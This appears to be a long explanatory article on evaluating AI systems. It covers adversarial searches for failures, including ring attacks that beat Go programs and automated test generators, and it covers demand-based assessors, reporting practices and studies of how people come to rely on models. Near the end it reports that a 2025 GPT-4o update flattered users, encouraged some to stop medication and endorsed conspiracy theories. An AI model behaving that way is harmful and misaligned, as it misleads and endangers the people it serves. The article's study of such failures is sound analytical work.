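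- **A different type of network.** The researchers built a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's. It also lost to ring attacks.

The defences made attacks harder. The opponent won 81% of its games against the final defender when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but became less effective as the defender searched further. Still, the defenders seem to have learned particular kinds of ring rather than the general idea, which beginners pick up easily. These experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and do not show how well today's Go programs would resist such attacks.

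### What each search rewards

The searches find different items because they reward different results. Suppose a model passes one item 2% of the time and another 50% of the time. A search that rewards failure scores them 0.98 and 0.50, so it favours the first. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation scores them 0.04 and 1, so it favours the second.

| Method | What it rewards | What the tester learns | What stays unknown |
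|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Go opponent | Any way of winning | That a reliable way to defeat the system exists | How often ordinary play leads there |
| ProbeLLM | Questions that lead to more failures | What kinds of mistake recur | The error rate in normal use |
| DeepJanus | Similar inputs with opposite outcomes, spread widely | Where success turns into failure | How large the failing region is |
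| Dynamic Boundary Evaluation | Items passed half the time | Where the model stands on a scale of ability | What the model always gets wrong |

A search for the boundary can miss the most important failures. If a model always fails when told to avoid a certain letter, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation gives no reward for items with that instruction, although anyone choosing work for the model would want to know about the failure. ProbeLLM would investigate it, but might use many questions to confirm it without finding the nearest task that the model can do.

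DeepJanus and Dynamic Boundary Evaluation also define a boundary differently. DeepJanus looks for frontier pairs, which are similar inputs where the system gets one right and the other wrong, while Dynamic Boundary Evaluation looks for questions the system answers correctly about half the time. A digit-reading program gives the same answer every time it sees the same image, so it has frontier pairs but no image that it reads correctly half the time. A chatbot's answers vary. If it has a 50% chance of answering each of two similar questions correctly, asking each once will produce one right and one wrong answer half the time. The questions will then look like a frontier pair, even though the chatbot is equally unreliable on both. The same could happen when ProbeLLM matches a failure with a nearby success, so testers should repeat both questions several times before trying to explain the difference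 between them.

### Faulty questions and missing ones

A search that rewards failure also rewards faulty questions. Suppose 5% of a generator's questions have a wrong reference answer, so that a correct reply counts as a failure. If a model fails 30% of the sound questions, it will have about 33.5 recorded failures per 100 questions, and 15% of them will be false. If a better model fails only 2% of the sound questions, it will have about 6.9 recorded failures per 100, and 72% of them will be false. The search can make this worse, because a faulty question looks like a reliable source of failures and its variants may have the same fault.

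Such faults are common. Saban, who works at Patronus AI, a company that sells tools for testing AI, had GPT-5.4 write 2,424 new tasks, and only 1,203 passed validation. ProbeLLM's use of code and web searches seems to help. In an audit of its questions, people judged 94% to be answerable and 94% of the reference answers to be correct, and they always agreed with the automatic judge. But about 6% of the reference answers were still wrong, which would matter a great deal in a search on a model that rarely fails.

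Discarding every question that all models fail would remove many faulty questions, but also the hardest valid ones. A better option is a check that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, such as the program that counts words or the guideline for bends in a road. Where no such check exists, people have to read the failures, starting with those the search relied on most.

A generator also limits what a search can find. DeepJanus varied only the shape of the road, always with two lanes of fixed width on a clear day. It found only one valid failure for the better steering system, but that result doesn't show how the system would handle fog or faded lane markings. ProbeLLM cannot find bad advice on questions without a definite answer, and Dynamic Boundary Evaluation can combine only the instructions on its list.

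Go has no such restriction, since the opponent could make any legal move, but a search can still miss a weakness. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before their opponent found it. The defender that Tseng and colleagues trained over nine rounds could beat every earlier opponent but still lost to a new one. After fixing a failure, developers should therefore check that the old failures are gone and run a new search against the repaired system.

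## Predicting failures from task demands, compared with an average score

An automated search finds a failure only by running the system on the input that causes it. Someone with a new request would rather know beforehand whether the system will succeed. Researchers call a separate model that makes such predictions an *assessor*.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built assessors that use an item's demands, such as how much logical reasoning or chemistry it requires. They call their collection of rated items ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Nature published the final version in 2026 under the same title, with the same main results.

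### Rating what an item demands

ADeLe rates every item on 18 scales:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
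| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; everyday life; formal sciences such as mathematics; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality, or how unlikely it is that the item has appeared elsewhere; volume, or how long a competent person would need |

The volume scale separates long items from those that need harder reasoning. Ten simple additions need no more quantitative reasoning than one, but they give a model more chances to make a mistake when all ten must be right for the item to be marked correct. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a question with four options.

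Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 (level 5 or higher). To make a level 3 in chemistry comparable to a level 3 in logic, the researchers tied the levels to how many people could solve an item. Roughly one person in 10^(l − 1) could solve an item at level l, or one in 100 at level 3. The researchers set the levels using this rule of thumb and some education statistics, and did not calibrate them by testing people.

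OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the items on each scale, following a written rubric with three example items per level. The items came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. After the researchers removed faulty items, 16,108 remained, with 289,944 ratings.

To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 items themselves and discussed those on which they differed widely. They measured agreement as

1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance expected from choosing levels at random).

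GPT-4o's agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.86. On this measure, identical ratings score 1, ratings one level apart score 0.83, and ratings two levels apart score 0.31, so GPT-4o was usually within about a level of the consensus. But the human raters belonged to the team that developed the scales, so outsiders using the same rubrics might agree less.

### From success rates to an ability

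Most items demand several things at once. If a model fails an item with a logic demand of 3 and a chemistry demand of 5, the failure reveals little about its logic. To measure success at level l on one scale, Zhou and colleagues therefore use only items on which no other demand is higher than l. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates. In its simplest form, it is the Rasch model's curve with an adjustable steepness:

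p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − a))),

where x is the demand level, k is the steepness and a is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. They define the model's *ability* as the area under the curve, which is

ln(1 + e^(ka)) / k.

This area is almost equal to *a* unless the model is very weak. For example, when *k* = 1 and *a* = 4.3, the area is 4.31. Using the area keeps a very weak model's ability from falling below zero.

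With k = 1, a model with an ability of 4.3 would pass 79% of items at level 3 and 91% at level 2, so a model can still fail items at levels below its ability.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an estimated ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, based on 3,785 items, of which it got 62% right. If someone added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest items, its average would fall below 40%. Its ability would stay the same, because its success rate at each level of difficulty would not change. A model's average scores on two benchmarks can therefore differ because one has a larger share of hard items.

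### Comparing abilities with demands

Zhou and colleagues illustrate prediction with a system that has four abilities, (1, 2, 4, 2), and an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The last row of this table uses the S-shaped curve with k = 1:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability minus demand | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| Chance of meeting the demand | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

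Comparing each demand with the corresponding ability predicts failure, because the second ability is two levels too low. The averages would suggest success, since the mean ability is 2.25 and the mean demand is only 1.25. Simplifying the item so that its second demand fell from 4 to 1 would raise the chance of meeting that demand to 73%.

It is harder to say how the four chances combine. If the system has to meet every demand and the chances are independent, it succeeds only 7% of the time. In their supplement, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead try several kinds of average. Leaving guessing aside, the ordinary mean gives 67% and the geometric mean 52%. The version that best separated successes from failures in their tests gives 57%, which still makes success more likely than failure. These formulas let a surplus in one ability make up for a shortage in another. That is sometimes realistic,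 as when a student derives a formula they have forgotten, but a system that doesn't know the date of an obscure battle can't work it out by reasoning.

The comparison works for a real model on whole benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues estimated that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in abstraction. A typical GSM8K problem demands levels of 2, 1 and 0 in the same three abilities, and the model solved 90.5% of the problems. It solved 13.3% of the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems where these demands are around 4 and sometimes 5.

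The model scored slightly lower on GPQA's science questions (59.1%) than on the easy half of OlymMATH (61.8%), even though GPQA demands less reasoning. This is probably because GPQA also demands knowledge of natural and applied sciences. These benchmarks are supposed to test reasoning, so a user who saw only the scores might conclude that the model reasons erratically.

By the researchers' criteria, none of the 20 benchmarks in ADeLe measured only what its makers intended. MedCalcBench, for example, tests medical calculation, but the demand that stood out was for attention, the ability to find the right details in the text. The criteria are strict, and real medical work also combines calculation with careful reading. Still, a hospital could not tell from a low MedCalcBench score alone whether to check the model's arithmetic or shorten the patient notes.

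### Predicting single items

Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each of 15 models instead of choosing a formula. Each assessor is a *random forest*, a large set of decision trees that each sort items by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the logic demand is above 3. The assessor combines the trees' results into a probability that the model will succeed on an item. Its only inputs are the item's 19 numbers.

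They scored the predictions by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the assessor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to a randomly chosen item that it got wrong, with ties counting as half.

For example, suppose the assessor gave three solved items probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failed items 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a solved item with a failed one. The solved item has the higher probability in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect assessor scores 1. An average score gives every item the same probability, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

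AUROC measures only the order of the predictions, and would not change if the assessor halved all its probabilities. So the researchers also checked calibration by grouping similar predictions and comparing each group with its actual success rate. The typical gap was about 1 percentage point on the benchmarks used for training, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Good calibration is not enough on its own, because predicting the average score for every item can be perfectly calibrated on familiar items without distinguishing those the system will get right from those it will get wrong.

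To test prediction on new tasks, they left whole tasks out of the assessor's training, and for new benchmarks they left out whole benchmarks. They also compared the demand ratings with three other kinds of input. These AUROCs are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| What the prediction uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 demand numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
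| Full text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average of numerical codes for the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's rating of difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned language model did as well as the demand ratings. Training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while training the assessor that used the ratings took four seconds on a laptop chip. The ratings were more useful on unfamiliar material. The assessor that used word codes did slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks, probably because it had learned which topics went with failure in the old benchmarks.

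The comparison with 0.5 overstates the method's advantage, because few people would predict every item from one overall average. They could instead use the model's average on each item's benchmark, which for GPT-4o ranged from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on date arithmetic. If the 20 benchmarks had equal numbers of items, this would give an AUROC of about 0.81 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.88 for its demand-based assessor. A table of 20 scores would therefore provide most of the benefit on familiar benchmarks. The demand ratings can also be used to make predictions on a new benchmark, where there is no score to look up.

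### Why reasoning models were harder to predict

Predictions for reasoning models got much worse on new benchmarks, while those for other models barely changed. These figures are from the preprint by Zhou and colleagues:

| Model | Reasoning model | Overall accuracy | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
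| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model | Yes | 70% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Zhou and colleagues suggest two causes for the decline on new material. Many benchmarks contain combinations of demands that the others lack, so leaving one out removes the only examples of those combinations. ADeLe also has few items that are too hard for the strongest models, so the assessors for those models have few clear failures to learn from.

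A shortage of hard items may explain part of the result for o1, but not the difference between GPT-4o and the DeepSeek model. Those two models answered about the same share of items correctly, so their assessors had about the same number of failures to learn from. Yet the DeepSeek model was much harder to predict on new benchmarks. Random variation in its answers probably isn't the cause either, since that would have lowered the AUROC just as much on familiar tasks.

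A better explanation may be that different kinds of model fail for different reasons. According to the supplement by Zhou and colleagues, the logic demand was among the five most useful inputs for predicting the OpenAI and Meta models, but outside the top ten for the DeepSeek models. Knowledge of natural sciences was fourth for DeepSeek and outside the top ten for the others. Nearly every benchmark has items that need some logic, while only a few need much chemistry. If a reasoning model fails mainly because it lacks specialist knowledge, leaving out a chemistry benchmark removes many of the examples needed to train the assessor. Training the assessor on several more science benchmarks would test this explanation. If it is right, predictions should improve more for reasoning models than for others.

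### What the demand ratings miss

The supplement acknowledges that two phrasings of a question would usually get the same ratings, even if a model answers one correctly and fails the other. This is a serious weakness for neighbouring tasks, because the assessor then gives both phrasings the same probability, and its AUROC on such pairs is 0.5, no better than an average score. Demand ratings can predict that a model will struggle with olympiad problems, but they can't find most frontier pairs. They may also fail to separate the car wash and coffee shop questions, since both look like everyday errands that need little reasoning.

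Much of the predictive power also comes from features that have little to do with abilities. An assessor that used only atypicality, volume and the difficulty of guessing had an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. Some demands also tend to rise together, so a failure on an item with high levels of both logic and abstraction does not show which demand the model could not meet.

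GPT-4o was the easiest of the 15 tested models to predict, and this wasn't because it had also rated the items. It might have given low ratings to items it could solve, but it was still the easiest to predict when the researchers repeated the rating with DeepSeek-V3, with an AUROC of 0.876 instead of 0.882. The quality of the rater does matter, since ratings by a small Llama model lowered the average AUROC on new benchmarks from 0.75 to 0.71.

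ADeLe covers some kinds of task thinly or not at all. Only about 300 items provide much information about how well a system models other minds. No items include pictures, although most of the leading models' mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam* involved them. Zhou and colleagues also left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones, such as giving advice or writing a report. They dropped about 12% of the remaining items because two language models did not confidently agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right.

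The newest models in the study, o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning models, date from December 2024 and January 2025. The scales stop at 5, and the best models solved a fair share of items at that level, so estimates of ability above 5 are extrapolations. The method could work for the models of late 2026, but only with harder items and higher levels. The researchers propose a second rubric, from 5 to 10, for items that now get the top rating.

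### Publishing results item by item

Nobody can build an assessor from an average score. If a developer reports only that a model got 62% of science questions right, readers can't work out how its success rate falls as questions get harder, or recalculate the score for their own mix of work. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues recommended in Science that researchers publish the result for each item, and Zhou and colleagues published these results for ADeLe.

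Public reporting is still far from this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was usually nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time.

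These figures cover settings and sources, not how many reports include results for each item. But a reader who can't find out how a developer ran a test is unlikely to find its 1,000 separate answers. Developers can share these answers through Every Eval Ever, a public repository that supplied results for the audit and accepts both overall scores and item-level results in a standard format.

Proposals for better reports mostly aim to make averages easier to interpret. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on the subject and designed a short summary of a model's test results. Their sample card for OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, lists a score of 85.1 on GSM8K and states that the prompt contained eight worked examples. These details would help someone repeat the test, but they don't show which problems the model got wrong.

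Reuel and colleagues go further by tracing each score to a particular part of a benchmark. A reader can see, for example, that GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH comes from a subset of 500 problems. Separate scores for algebra and geometry would give a rough map of where a model fails, but they would not reveal a weakness that affects both subjects, such as difficulty with long calculations. Anyone with the item-level results could look for such a weakness.

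Developers may train on published test items, so Kelly and colleagues kept most of their exam private. Testers could instead publish each item's demand ratings and the model's result, without the question. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the 19 ratings predicted success at least as well as the question's full text did, so readers would lose little. However, they would have to trust the ratings, because they could not check them against the questions.

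### The case for a single number

Average scores remain popular for good reason, since a model that does better than another on one benchmark usually does better on others too. If this pattern is strong enough, buyers and researchers can rank models by one number instead of studying dozens of tables.

*Factor analysis* tests how far this is true. It takes many models' scores on many benchmarks and looks for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that would explain the correlations between the scores. Zhou and colleagues describe two such studies. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a single general factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors that explained much of the variation, and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Zhou and colleagues think the results differ because the studies used different samples of models.

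Correlated results also make testing cheaper. The supplement cites two teams who estimated a new model's score on a whole benchmark from a selected subset of its items. Even a random subset can be enough to rank two models. Suppose one gets 80% of items right and the other 70%, and their results are independent. On 100 items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of

√((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 100) ≈ 0.061.

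The true difference of 0.10 is 1.64 times the standard error of the measured difference, so the better model scores higher about 95% of the time. Mapping each model's failures across 50 kinds of task would take thousands of test items.

The ranking can be right while the average is a poor guide to any particular item. Here are three invented models, tested on equal numbers of questions with and without pictures:

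| Model | Text only | With pictures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| B | 94% | 60% | 77% |
| C | 98% | 70% | 84% |

Across the models, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. A factor analysis would yield one factor, and the average ranks the models correctly for both kinds of question. Yet model C fails 2% of text questions and 30% of picture questions. Predicting C's results from the kind of question gives an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.5 from its average score.

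Factor analysis can't detect this problem, because it explains differences between models. If pictures are harder for every model by a similar amount, they don't change how the models compare. A user who has already chosen model C needs to know how its performance varies between items.

A single dimension works better when it describes items as well as models. GPT-4o's rating of difficulty from 1 to 5 gave an AUROC of 0.70 on new benchmarks, close to the 0.75 from all 19 demand ratings. A user with no time for a full set of ratings could therefore learn a good deal from one judgment of how hard each request is.

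A single ranking is least reliable among models of similar strength, which is where buyers need it most. The 15 models in ADeLe ranged from 10% to 84% accuracy, and almost any test would put the weakest below the strongest. The best models of late 2026 are much closer together, and their order depends on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard harness, while Astra was much more consistent on *Humanity's First Exam*. Zhou and colleagues found that, in their older models, knowledge depended mostly on size and reasoning mostly on how the developer trained the model, which may explain such reversals. A small reasoning model and a large ordinary one could have the same average score but fail on quite different tasks.

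Predicting failures on single items can help even when the models are ranked correctly. If the models that score 80% and 70% make their errors independently, the lower-ranked one is right and the higher-ranked one wrong on 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of items. A user who always picks the higher-ranked model gets all of these items wrong, but an assessor for each model could identify some of them in advance. Real models share many of their errors, so the gain would usually be smaller.

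## Studies of how people judge where a system will work

Few people who use a model have an assessor to warn them of failures, so most decide for themselves what to give it and which answers to believe. Gans argues that users have to learn from experience where a system is reliable, and experiments show how they can misjudge this while learning.

### The experiment with consultants

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested what happens when skilled professionals use a model without knowing where it fails. Each of the 758 participants, all early-career consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The consultants had good reason to try because the best performers would be named to their supervisors.

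About half of them (385) did 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 could do this kind of work from simple prompts.

The other 373 participants had to recommend which of a fictional company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Given the instructions and both files, GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion.

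| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand task: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 made the consultants faster and their work better. On the brand task, it also made them faster, but they were right 19 percentage points less often on average. The introduction to prompting may have made this worse, perhaps by increasing the consultants' confidence in the model, but the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08 to 0.10).

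Graders who did not know the right answer scored the recommendations for coherence. The researchers' estimates imply that wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7, while correct ones written without it scored just under 6. A manager who chose the more coherent recommendation would therefore often have chosen the wrong one.

### What a single failed task can show

The loss of accuracy on the brand task is well established because hundreds of people attempted it. But they all attempted the same task, so the number of participants, like the number of variants in GSM-Symbolic, provides little evidence about other tasks. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could mislead professionals on realistic work, but not how often this happens. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the use of a single task a limitation.

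The task was also unusual. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, explains in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* that BCG designed it to exploit the model's blind spots, and that it was hard to find a task that people did consistently better than the model. If anything, this difficulty suggests that such tasks were uncommon in the consultants' work, though nobody counted the tasks that the designers tried and rejected.

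The experiment also does not show where GPT-4's competence ends. The shoe and brand tasks differ in subject, in the material consultants read, and in whether there was one right answer. Any of these differences could explain why GPT-4 helped with the shoe task and hurt with the brand task. A closer comparison would keep the brand task but move the crucial details from the interviews into the spreadsheet. If GPT-4 then stopped hurting consultants' performance, the problem would be in combining the two sources.

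Dell'Acqua and colleagues count a task as outside the "frontier" if people do worse on it with AI than without it, so the frontier depends on the people as well as the model. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and its users accept every answer. The task is then outside the frontier for experts who would be right 85% of the time on their own, and inside it for beginners who would be right 50% of the time.

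The results describe GPT-4 in April 2023, and a newer model may well solve the brand task. But people could still make the consultants' mistake with newer models. The consultants were free to ignore GPT-4, and most of their colleagues without it got the answer right, so the loss came from relying on it for the wrong task.

### What people infer from one answer

Unlike the consultants, who did not choose their tasks, people in ordinary use try a few questions and then decide what else a model can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this inference the *human generalization function* and collected 18,972 examples of it.

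In each example, a person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The person then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Someone who sees a model answer a question about a television comedy learns little about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more pairs of that kind in the next stage.

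On 492 new pairs, BERT achieved an AUROC of 0.81 in predicting whether people would revise their estimates. A method that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and GPT-4, given ten examples, scored 0.64. People's inferences are thus fairly regular and depend on what the questions are about. BERT also predicted more revisions after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

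People's inferences about where a model will work can follow a regular pattern and still be wrong. In one puzzle, players swap positions during a football match, and the solver has to say where one of them ends up. People who saw a model solve one version became more confident that it would solve another with nearly the same wording. Meta's Llama 2 70B solved the first version but failed the second.

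### When a better model gets worse work

If people choose tasks by such inferences, a more capable model can have a higher error rate in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else, and its user notices this. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus. Its user sees it do multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it every mathematics problem.

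Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The first model answers 100 questions, all correctly. The second answers 300 and gets 200 right, so its error rate is 33% instead of zero. If a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one subtracts c, the first model is worth 100 and the second is worth 200 − 100c. The second is worse for the user only if c is greater than 1, meaning that an error does more harm than a right answer does good.

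To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations match a model's results. If a person gives a model a probability b of answering a question correctly, the score for that question is

- b if the model is right, and
- α(1 − b) if the model is wrong.

They average the scores and divide by the largest possible average, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. The number α is the weight on errors. It corresponds to a user who relies on a model only when the probability of success is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 a threshold of 99%. BERT supplied the estimates of what people would believe. These are the scores for three of the eight models:

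| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which matters most where mistakes have serious consequences.

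The reversal is much smaller than this ranking suggests. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. The figures imply that people would give both GPT-4 and Alpaca, a far weaker model, a roughly 60% chance of answering such questions correctly, with a difference of only a point or two. Each score is also based on a sample of 500 pairs of questions. A user who requires a 99% chance of a correct answer but estimates it at 60% would not use the model, so the score measures misplaced confidence rather than the resulting harm.

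A safer reading is that people were hardly better at anticipating GPT-4's failures than those of a much weaker model. Even this reading is limited, because participants judged an unnamed model from a single answer, while regular users see many answers and may learn from them. People's expectations may also have changed since 2024.

### Errors on questions that people find easy

People most naturally expect a model to fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this expectation on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. In a survey, people estimated how likely an average person was to fail each item, which put all the items on one difficulty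 scale from 0 to 100. For example, unscrambling "efe" has a difficulty of 18, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" has a difficulty of 50.

Nearly all the models became less accurate as the expected difficulty rose, so people's sense of difficulty is a useful guide. But people could not use it to find a range of difficulty where the models were reliable. Most models still made errors on the easiest items, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty. The clearest exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

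The survey's participants were mostly not experts, so "easy" is relative here. Even a question about cities near Toronto has a difficulty of 92. On that benchmark, errors on the easiest questions do not conflict much with what people expect. The anagrams are better evidence because they include three-letter words.

The researchers also separated wrong answers from *avoidance*, where a model declines to answer or writes something that is not an answer. Early models avoided many questions. Later models, trained to follow instructions, nearly always answered, and gave wrong answers to some questions that earlier models had avoided. They did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, so a user could not take an answer as a sign that the model was able to answer correctly.

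Whether this makes the later models less reliable depends on the measure. These invented figures follow the pattern:

| | Right | Avoided | Wrong | Share of actual answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 20 | 60 | 20 | 50% |
| Later model | 60 | 2 | 38 | 39% |

The later model gives nearly twice as many wrong answers per 100 questions, yet each answer it gives is more likely to be right. The danger is that its users may stop checking, whereas users of the early model soon learn to check everything.

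In a second survey, people judged whether a model's answers were right. If they caught nearly all the errors on easy items, they could still use the model safely there. They did so only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. On the other benchmarks, people often accepted wrong answers. They did not become more suspicious as questions got harder, although the models made more errors.

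None of the models in the paper reasons at length before answering or uses tools. In a later collection of examples from 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues show OpenAI's o1-preview solving a very long anagram but failing to unscramble "myyum". They describe these examples as anecdotal, and a few failures can't show how often such errors occur. The leading models' scores on *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that errors on easy questions have become much rarer since then. It is also harder for people to stay alert for rarer errors, so the second survey would be worth repeating with current models.

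### How people react to errors on easy tasks

In the more recent *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the experiment does not depend on the abilities of any particular model. Each person saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

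The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. If their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, they got to use the tool and paid that price, not their bid. It was therefore in their interest to bid what the chance was worth to them.

People who had seen more errors bid less, but the bids moved surprisingly little:

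| Errors seen, of 10 | Average bid | Expected reward at the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The expected reward fell by 20 cents, and the average bid fell by 6 cents. Participants had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams, so they may have allowed for their own mistakes. Some may also have disliked the risk. Even so, they seem to have undervalued the tool most when it was most reliable.

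The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The data make it unlikely that the true difference is as large as 5 cents, the smallest the researchers considered meaningful. In survey answers, people's expectations fell slightly more after errors on simple diagrams, but this did not clearly affect what they would pay.

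Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate unusual errors as long as the pattern is easy to see. The pattern was easy to see in their experiment because all the errors lay at one end of the range and the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty. With chatbots, there is no such order. The average bid is also a poor measure of whether people responded in the most useful way, by bidding less on simple diagrams and more on complex ones. Someone who did this perfectly could have the same average bid as someone who had noticed nothing.

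### Separate and merged measures

People can judge a system better if its test results show where it fails. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) studies this for systems that answer questions in stages, such as finding relevant documents and then writing an answer from them. Guo argues that diagnosing such a system requires at least as many independent measures as it has stages, so a single score is not enough.

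Suppose one system finds the right documents 90% of the time and uses them correctly 60% of the time, while another has these rates reversed. Both answer 54% of questions correctly, so the overall score doesn't show that the first needs better writing and the second needs better search.

A measure named after one stage of a system can still depend on other stages. Guo tested a common measure of "faithfulness", which is supposed to show whether the written answer sticks to the documents. The measure changed about as much when Guo altered the search stage as when the writing stage changed. Someone who trusted the name could therefore spend weeks repairing the wrong stage.

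In a small experiment with planted faults, Guo also found that readers of separate measures located the faults more often than readers of merged ones. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it identified both of two faults, which is hard to do from a single number. The result supports the argument for separate measures, but it is weak evidence of how much they would help with ordinary faults, which often affect a single stage.

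### What users report after release

Tests contain only the situations that someone thought to include. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the updated model encouraged some people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI had not recognised the problem before release. Users complained on social media, and the company withdrew the update after about a week.

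Complaints exposed the fault in this case because it affected almost everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. Social media is much less likely to expose a fault that affects few people or is dull to read about. Some posts also misrepresent normal use, because people provoke a model to get a striking reply.

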